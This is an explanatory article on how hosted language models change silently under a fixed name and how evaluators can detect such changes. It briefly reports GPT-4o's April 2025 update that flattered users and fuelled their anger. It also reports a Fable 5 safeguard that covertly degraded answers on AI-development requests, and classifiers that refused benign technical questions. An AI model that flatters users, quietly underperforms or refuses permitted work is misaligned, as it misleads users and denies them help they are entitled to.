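From 5 August the router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming input limit of one million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to traffic balancing on 29 August made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The router also tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so a long task could go wrong from start to finish. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The error was much rarer for customers who used the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon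 Bedrock and affecting less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The drop in a benchmark score equals the share of requests affected multiplied by the average loss on each. Suppose accuracy were 20 percentage points lower on misrouted requests than on others. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 0.16 points, too little to notice. At 16%, it would fall by 3.2 points, enough to reverse the ranking of models A and B in the earlier example. Two runs in the same month, under the same dated name, could then differ by about three points because they started at different hours.

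On 25 August a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began assigning high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some answers in English contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault involved sampling, numerical precision and inference software. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The models calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the servers dropped the best token from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed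 it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in the approximate method. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt might work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic repaired this by switching to an exact method and doing more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. It warned that token selection might now differ slightly near the cut-off for improbable tokens, and that some users might want to adjust the setting that controls this cut-off. The repaired system therefore also differed slightly from the one customers had used in July.

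The faults were hard to find partly because Anthropic runs its models on three types of chip, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each fault showed different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether this flexibility was worth slower development and a worse experience for customers. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic described it in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

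Anthropic's own benchmarks did not detect the loss of quality that users reported. The company said the tests weren't sensitive enough, and noted that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If those benchmarks barely moved, many public scores from the same weeks may be about right. However, a steady benchmark score is weak evidence that the system behind it hasn't changed.

### When another model answers

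A safety filter can also change which model answers a question. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses automated classifiers to check every request for dangerous content, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model may answer a flagged question instead.

By contrast, a flagged API request to Fable 5 returns a refusal unless the caller has added a `fallbacks` setting, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. With that setting, the API can pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The reply's `model` field then shows Opus 4.8, and a usage record lists each attempt. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API may send later messages straight to Opus for about an hour. One flagged message early in a long agent task could therefore result in Opus handling most of the task.

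*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), describes the filters as deliberately conservative and warns that benign work sometimes triggers them too. A benchmark in biology or computer security is likely to contain many ordinary technical questions that could do so.

Suppose such a benchmark has 200 questions and the classifiers flag 40 of them. Fable 5 answers the other 160 and gets 128 right, while Opus 4.8 would get 24 of the flagged 40 right. The evaluator could report any of these scores for "Claude Fable 5":

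| Treatment of the 40 flagged questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 128 of 200 | 64% |
| Let Opus 4.8 answer | 152 of 200 | 76% |
| Leave them out | 128 of 160 | 80% |

The 64% fairly describes what a customer gets from the API without fallback, and the 76% what a customer gets with it. The 80% describes Fable 5 only on the questions its filters let through. None of the three measures how well the model could answer all 200 questions without the filters.

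An evaluator may produce the 64% by accident. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, which makes it look the same as a genuine failure. Inspect can stop with an error when a model refuses. If the evaluator allows fallback to another model, Inspect logs which model produced each answer.

The flagged set can change while the model ID stays the same. Anthropic says it has been revising Fable 5's safeguards since launch to reduce false alarms. If a revision cleared 15 of the 40 flagged questions and Fable 5 answered 12 of those 15 correctly, the first score in the table would rise from 64% to 70% with the same weights. Different accounts may also get different results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one of the factors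 in the company's work on the safeguards for Opus 5. If a caller sets `fallbacks` to `"default"`, the request uses Anthropic's recommended substitute, which can change. An evaluator can avoid that by naming the substitute in the request.

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that, unlike these substitutions, left no record. When users asked for help with developing advanced language models, the system could make its answers less useful without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch documentation, which says the methods included rewriting the prompt and applying steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. The system did not fall back to another model, so the model name in the reply would not have revealed the change.

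Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That average is misleading for an evaluator, because a benchmark on training large models could consist almost entirely of the requests the safeguard targeted, and a low score would have looked like a lack of ability. After protests, the company apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic's current documentation lists the category among the reasons the API returns for a refusal.

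### Connecting a published evaluation to the served model

Evaluators knew about these cases because Anthropic described them. Two audits have looked at how much providers disclose in general. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, reviewed the public documentation of seven providers that develop models and six that host them. It checked whether an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation to the system now in service. This required a version number for the evaluated model, a matching identifier in the API, and a clear account of which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation. None of the providers met the full standard.

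The paper also reports four small experiments on deployed systems:

- One looked at replies that steer the user away from a risky request without openly refusing it. A test that counts only refusals would miss them.
- Another compared the behaviour of DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses where providers offer a model.
- A third compared languages within a single deployment.
- The last repeated its requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove chance variation.

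Behaviour varied in all four respects, but the experiments could not identify the cause. A model with fixed weights may well behave differently in English and in another language, so the language result shows the limits of an English-only evaluation but is weak evidence of updates. The 30-day result is more relevant to silent updates, but batch size can still affect the output even when the settings remove randomness from word choice.

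Abraham and Bucknall came to a similar conclusion about the nine companies they studied. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic identified the model it had evaluated as a fixed version available through the API. Even so, some of Anthropic's results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but does not specify which of the evaluated systems corresponds to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the snapshot developers could request. No company offered outsiders a way to confirm that a reply came from the evaluated model.

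Both audits examined documentation, and neither found a provider serving a different model from the one it had evaluated. The ICML paper found only that outsiders can't tell whether this happens, which is a weaker claim than its title. Abraham and Bucknall's scores also depend on one person's reading of the documents, although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards.

### A whole dependency tree and a single entry

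Modelina's lockfile covers every direct and indirect dependency of the project. An equivalent file for a hosted model would have separate entries for the weights, their numerical format, the inference program, the compiler, the type of chip, the hidden instructions, each safety classifier and the default settings. A model ID covers only the weights, so the provider can change the rest under the same ID.

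An npm lockfile doesn't fix the operating system or the processor either, but a library such as Modelina should generate the same data models on any ordinary computer. This gap matters more for a language model, which may give different answers on different types of chip. Even a complete list of the serving stack wouldn't guarantee identical answers unless the provider also used software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size.

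Of the services in Abraham and Bucknall's study, Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, comes closest to software version pinning. It identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps older versions available under their hashes. An evaluator who uses only the API receives just the model's answers, and so has to trust that Replicate ran the requested version. Abraham and Bucknall therefore overstate what the API alone allows when they say that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical.

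## How far scores have moved when the model or the scorer changed

Outsiders rarely see a hosted model change, so an evaluator who gets an unexpected score needs to know how large a shift such a change could cause. Some researchers have compared two dated versions of a model, which shows what users of an alias would experience when it switched between them. Others have sent the same questions to the same model name over weeks or months. A score can also move while the model stays the same, if the person or program marking the answers changes.

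### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison. It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 on the same prompts. GPT-4's accuracy at telling 500 prime numbers from 500 composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what random guessing would score, while GPT-3.5's accuracy improved.

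The first version of the paper reported larger changes on a test of 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, but a test with only primes can't separate the ability to identify them from a tendency to answer "prime".

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. On a test made up only of primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Narayanan and Kapoor considered all four versions equally bad at the task.

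The balanced test only partly supports this criticism. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, which is consistent with the June version of GPT-4's score but not with the March version's 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor used only hard composites, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the disagreement.

Their broader objection was that the study measured behaviour rather than capability. A model acquires its capabilities during pre-training, a long and expensive process that developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, affects which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a prompt. Developers fine-tune regularly, so a model's behaviour is likely to change much more than its capabilities.

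Chen and colleagues later added a test whose results fit this account. They asked the models to count happy numbers, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 if you keep replacing them with the sum of the squares of their digits. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Accuracy therefore fell mostly because the June version gained little from step-by-step prompting, a standard technique. A different prompt might have recovered the ability, but this comparison can't show whether it would have.

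The table gives a selection of the GPT-4 results.

| Task | What the score counts | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Programming, code as returned | Programs that pass the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programming, extra text removed | Programs that pass the tests | 52.0% | 70.0% |
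| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Research questions, using a search agent | Answers that match exactly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion survey | Questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The two programming rows describe the same 50 problems. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper counted this against the model without checking whether the code was correct. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version scored higher than the March version. An evaluator would therefore have reported either a large drop or an improvement, depending on a small difference in the scoring script.

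The agent's score of 1.2% in March was also partly due to formatting. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but did not write it in the format the agent software required, so the software returned an error.

These shifts are too large to be explained by chance. On the opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed between two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5, and 7.0% differed between two runs of the June version, but 27% differed between the March and June versions.

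A benchmark score reflects both a model's ability and its response to a prompt, so an update that changes either can make scores hard to compare. Which of the two changed matters when someone uses the score to argue that a model got worse. Chen and colleagues' study is weaker evidence of silent updates than its reputation suggests. They could run the comparison only because OpenAI still offered both snapshots, and only developers who had requested the alias `gpt-4` would have got the new behaviour without choosing it.

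### Following one alias through 2023

For *ChatLog* (2023), Tu, Li and colleagues sent the same 1,000 everyday questions to the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` three times a day from March 2023. Once a month they also ran a set of 38,730 questions covering 20 tasks, such as detecting spam, recognising emotions and solving school mathematics problems.

The daily results moved in steps. One measure, the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in a human reference answer, averaged 0.282 until 23 March, about 0.296 from then until 27 June, and 0.246 from then until early October. Within each period, the standard deviation of the daily averages was below 0.004, so both steps stand out. Tu and colleagues link them to new versions of the model, which OpenAI put behind the alias about two weeks after releasing them.

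The monthly results show roughly how far scores typically shift. Between April and May, when the alias appears not to have moved, the median change across the 20 tasks was 0.4 percentage points. Between June and July, when it did move, the median change was 2.8 points, and 16 of the 20 scores fell. The spam detection score fell 7.6 points and the school mathematics score 4.6. The score on a reading-comprehension test had already fallen almost 10 points around the March step.

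The June update that Tu and colleagues detected was probably the move to the snapshot that Chen and colleagues found much better at recognising primes. An evaluator who ran only the prime-number test would have concluded that GPT-3.5 had improved, even though scores fell on most of the tasks in *ChatLog*.

Individual answers can also change while the average score stays steady. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a study in which Google's Gemini classified twelve mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart. In between, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini classified seven tasks correctly each time, but the two sets of seven were different. With only twelve tasks, chance could account for some of that difference. The medical exam in the 2023 study shows the same pattern on a larger scale. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points,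 but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version also corrected some earlier mistakes.

### Eighteen months of bandgap predictions

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four OpenAI models to predict a material's bandgap from its chemical formula, over 18 months ending in December 2025. The bandgap is the energy, measured in electronvolts (eV), that an electron needs before it can carry current. The team kept the prompts and the test set fixed, ran each question ten times and used the most common answer.

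They measure error as root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. For each model they report the average error over all the test dates and the largest deviation from that average on any one date. The last column gives this percentage converted to electronvolts.

| Model | Average error | Largest deviation | In eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 eV | 13% | 0.11 |
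| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% | 0.46 |

These percentages are maximums, not typical changes. A maximum tends to grow with the number of test dates, and part of each figure is ordinary variation between runs. Venugopal and colleagues recommend that others report exact version strings, but in their main text they call the models only "GPT-4", "GPT-4o" and so on, and don't say whether they requested aliases or snapshots. So for most of the table, readers can't distinguish an alias moving to a new snapshot from a change to the model behind a fixed snapshot name.

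The 43% for GPT-4o is poor evidence of a silent update. Venugopal and colleagues attribute it to an undocumented change to the endpoint on 20 November 2024. OpenAI's changelog for that date announces a new snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, and mentions no change to the `gpt-4o` alias. According to a reply in *Does choosing GPT4o as a model for an Open AI assistant*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, `gpt-4o` still ran the August snapshot after the November one was available. If the team had been requesting `gpt-4o`, the release alone should not have affected their results. If they had switched to the new snapshot, they were comparing two models with different names.

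The fine-tuned model varied less but may be more informative. OpenAI's changelog lists dated snapshots as the starting points for fine-tuning, so a customer's fine-tuned model probably doesn't follow an alias. Its 13% variation would then come from the serving stack, chance or both. Venugopal and colleagues do not separate these causes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A daily user of GPT-4o that week would have encountered at least three configurations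 under the same name.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The episode is a warning about benchmarks because OpenAI's own tests had mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI gives no scores from before and after the update, so the size of the change on any benchmark is unknown. Mathematics and programming tests run that weekend might not have shown any change.

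It's also uncertain which API users received the update. Both OpenAI's statement and its earlier, shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, refer to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and neither names an API model. The most likely candidate is `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 to point to the GPT-4o model then in use in ChatGPT. A month before the episode, Willison called this alias risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. Users of `gpt-4o` were probably unaffected. A post in another forum thread, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, describes `gpt-4o` as still pointing to the August 2024 snapshot while ChatGPT ran a newer model.

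### Three months under one snapshot name

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, measured how much a score moves when an evaluator keeps requesting the same snapshot, which none of these cases shows. From 5 August to 31 October 2025 they sent `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` the same physics problem ten times every three hours, with the same settings, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1.

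The average score was 0.632, with no significant trend over the three months, and weekly averages barely moved. On this problem, the snapshot showed no sign of the lasting step changes that Tu and colleagues found under an alias.

Tschisgale and Wulff did find shorter-term fluctuations. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths, and found six waves stronger than their threshold for chance. Together these accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages, and the combined pattern had a range of 0.139, or about 14% of the scale. They suggest that the model's performance follows a daily rhythm that changes over the week. At busy times, a provider may save computing power by, for example, sending requests to a compressed copy of the model.

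This explanation is plausible but untested, since the study had no data on OpenAI's traffic or servers. It also doesn't match the waves exactly. There was no peak at 24 hours, and a wave that should have appeared at 28.0 hours appeared at 30.9. Each wave alone moved the score by only about 0.015 in either direction. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so an average of ten answers has a standard error of about 0.08. For an evaluator who asked this one question ten times, chance would have been a larger source of error than the time of day. A daily rhythm could matter more on a benchmark with thousands of questions, where chance variation is much smaller, provided that the rhythm affects other questions in the same way.

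*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a test in which researchers ran the same setup with GPT-4.1 on five days, including a weekend. Responses arrived faster at the weekend, but average performance stayed roughly the same. More runs failed on Monday and Wednesday, which the researchers considered normal fluctuation. Five days are too few to rule out a weekly pattern, but the results don't suggest a large one.

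Providers also make deliberate changes without renaming the model, and they usually don't publish the effect on scores. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and said some uses might improve. A month earlier, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers by changing the serving software, and said the weights were the same.

### When the scorer changes

Many benchmarks need a judgement about each answer, such as whether it is helpful or offensive. A person or another hosted model may make that judgement, and either can change.

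Perspective, a hosted service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates how toxic text is, and researchers have used it to compare language models. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues showed that rescoring the same texts with a later version changed published comparisons. A team that copies an older model's toxicity score from a paper and then scores its own model may therefore be comparing two versions of Perspective as well as two language models. The newer model could look safer only because the later version of Perspective gives lower scores to the same text.

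Human judges change too. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, either as dated snapshots or as open weights. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

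Changes in the models are unlikely to explain the rise, because it appeared for 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models, including open-weight ones, and so many separate services would have had to get worse together. The rise also remained after controls for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, which suggests that changes in the prompts did not cause it, although the vote log does not contain the prompts themselves. Verdicts from the same voter on the same pair also became harsher. That result is slightly uncertain because the log identifies voters by their network address, which several people may share.

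The rankings hardly moved. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that people had come to expect more as AI improved. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model at the end would be expected to beat the average model at the start about 78% of the time.

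A judge model, which is a language model that marks another model's answers, can produce the same kind of error. Let *s* be the share of answers that are really acceptable, *a* the judge's chance of accepting an acceptable answer and *b* its chance of accepting an unacceptable one. The reported score is then

*a* × *s* + *b* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The reported score is 69.5%. If an update makes the judge stricter, so that it accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, the score falls five points to 64.5%, even though the tested model has not changed.

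If the same judge scores two models, the reported gap is (*a* − *b*) times the real gap. In this example, *a* − *b* is 0.85 both before and after the update, so the reported gap stays the same, much as the Chatbot Arena rankings did. This holds only if the judge treats both models' answers alike, so an update that made the judge prefer longer answers could reverse the ranking.

Some 2023 results for GPT-4 show how badly a model used as a judge could fail after an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. The March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mostly because the June version capitalised the word. If a benchmark had used GPT-4 as its judge, a scoring script that accepted only lower-case answers would have rejected almost every verdict from the June version. The June version also refused to answer most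 opinion questions, so as a judge it could refuse to say which of two essays is better.

Evaluators can correct for a changed scorer more easily than for a changed model. If they saved the model's answers, they can score the old and new ones with the same judge and compare the results fairly. They can't do the same when the model has changed, because its old version would have to answer the new questions.

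### What size of shift to expect

No study has taken a representative sample of updates, and large drops attract more attention than scores that stay the same. The best evidence on ordinary updates to the model behind an alias is still *ChatLog*, which found a median shift of 2.8 points but covers only one model from 2023. DeepSeek's October 2026 change to the model behind `deepseek-flash` produced a shift of similar size, raising its reported score on Humanity's Last Exam by 5.8 points. Scores have shifted by 30 points or more when an update changed how a model formats its answers, whether it reasons before answering or which questions it refuses.

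Changes under a fixed snapshot appear to be smaller and mostly temporary. Tschisgale and Wulff found no lasting shift in three months, and Anthropic's serving faults of August 2025 were temporary. But Tschisgale and Wulff tested only one snapshot on one physics problem, which is weak evidence for a general rule. No comparable measurements exist for repairs such as the one to GPT-6 Sol, which may well have permanently raised scores on visual tasks.

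In the earlier example, model B beat model A by three points. If the evaluator tested A under an alias, a single update between the two tests could have erased or doubled that gap. With a snapshot, chance variation between runs is a more likely source of error than a lasting change to the model.

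## Testing whether the served model has changed

An evaluator who returns to a hosted model after six months has no file to hash, but can ask the same questions again and compare the answers. Requiring an exact match, as package managers do with file hashes, doesn't work because the answers can differ even when the model is the same. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to hosted copies of two small open-weight models and to copies on their own machines, with settings that always pick the most probable token. The hosted and local answers never matched exactly, probably because of rounding on the chips and differences between the providers' software.

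The evaluator therefore has to replace the hash check with a statistical test. Let *P* be the distribution of the model's answers on the first date and *Q* the distribution on the second. The evaluator collects a sample from each and measures how far apart the two samples are. They then calculate the p-value, which is how often a gap at least that large would arise by chance if *P* and *Q* were the same. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5%, the evaluator concludes that something has changed. The threshold sets the rate of false alarms, and the test's power is the share of real changes it catches.

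Unlike a matching hash, a high p-value doesn't show that the system is unchanged, since the samples may have been too small to detect a change. The evaluator also has to collect the first sample before the provider replaces the old system.

Rerunning the benchmark itself to check for changes is expensive and often fails to detect them. Cai and colleagues found that storing Llama 3 70B in 8-bit numbers lowered its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 78.17% to 77.84%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project called DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

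### Measuring one token's probabilities

Some APIs can return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely candidates for each token. A logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token, so a token with a 61% chance has a logprob of about −0.5. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" as a prompt, request one token in reply, and keep only the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates.

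Batching makes these numbers fluctuate even on an unchanged server. The team therefore repeats the request on both dates and averages each token's logprob. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they fill in the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value can't be higher. The distance between the two dates is

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen, *a*ᵢ is the average logprob of token *i* on the first date and *b*ᵢ is its average on the second. In the invented example below, each average comes from ten replies.

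| Token | Average in March | Average in September | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| "x" | −3.00 | −3.30 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.57, so *S* is 0.57 / 3 = 0.19. A permutation test shows whether a value this large could plausibly be due to chance. The evaluator pools the 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recalculates *S* and repeats this 1,000 times. If nothing changed between March and September, grouping the replies by date should give an *S* similar to those from the random groupings. If only four of the 1,000 random groupings give 0.19 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the evaluator concludes that the system has changed.

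Logprobs reduce the number of replies the test needs because each one gives a token's probability directly. In the example, the chance of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 54%. Without logprobs, an evaluator would have to estimate those percentages by counting how often the model chose "Hello", and would need roughly 800 replies on each date for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

To measure their method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some versions a little further, added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted some of the weights in others. They compared their method with two others. One compares accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The other, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed in *Model Equality Testing*, tests whole answers.

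The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that it measures a larger distance for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are what an evaluator would pay to send each of a method's prompts once an hour for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost per year |
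|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The margins of error for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear difference between them is price. Logprob tracking often detected a single step of further training on one example. LoRA fine-tuning, which makes much smaller changes to the model, was hard to detect with all three methods.

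### Four months of live monitoring

The low price let Chauvin and colleagues send the prompt "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They could not know when a model had actually changed, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each set of 24 replies with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if the distance between the two sets was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

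They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none, although at the average rate they would have had about six.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. About four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly serve such models, so most of the changes would have affected them even if they were no more likely to change than others. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone keep a copy, but it doesn't guarantee a stable service.

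The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. The 37 cases therefore remain suspected changes, though the strict threshold makes it unlikely that many were due to chance.

Few APIs return the logprobs that this method needs. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Anthropic's API returned none when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. Providers can also add restrictions. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, although its own API still accepted a limit of one.

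### Tests that need only text

Model Equality Testing works with any API that returns text. The evaluator asks the model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, collects about ten continuations of each on both dates and compares them in pairs. The similarity of two continuations is the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two dates is then

average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

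If the system hasn't changed, a March answer should resemble a September answer as much as it resembles another March answer, and the distance between the two sets should be close to zero. If answers from the same date agree at 24% of positions and answers from different dates agree at 18%, the distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models whose weights had been compressed or whose text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its source, and the median power was 77.4%. The method had a low AUC in the later comparison because Chauvin and colleagues made much smaller changes. Power also varies from model to model. Cai and colleagues found that the same test detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time on smaller models.

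In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to compare 31 commercial endpoints with the Llama weights that Meta had published. Eleven differed, and each audit cost less than $1. Every endpoint run by the search company Perplexity failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights, so different sampling settings could explain some of the gap. The endpoints of Together AI, which Gao's coauthor Percy Liang co-founded, all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

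Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper text-only test. It uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most probable first token of the answer. At a temperature of 0, small numerical fluctuations on the server determine which one the model returns, so the same prompt may return "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

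These prompts, which the team calls border inputs, are easy to find. The evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Of 131 endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. The evaluator then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later sends each one three more times.

Three answers to one prompt are too few to tell whether a model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, the chance of getting the same one three times in a row is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so an unchanged model would often look as if it had changed. With ten answers, the chance is about 0.2%. The team keeps the number of answers per prompt low and averages the results over five prompts. In tests on altered models, this gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67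 a year.

A later study checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. It found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different thresholds and the later one covered only inexpensive endpoints over a short period.

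The method requires access to the first word the model produces. It failed on two endpoints that ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and hid their reasoning, which is a serious limitation now that many leading models reason before they answer.

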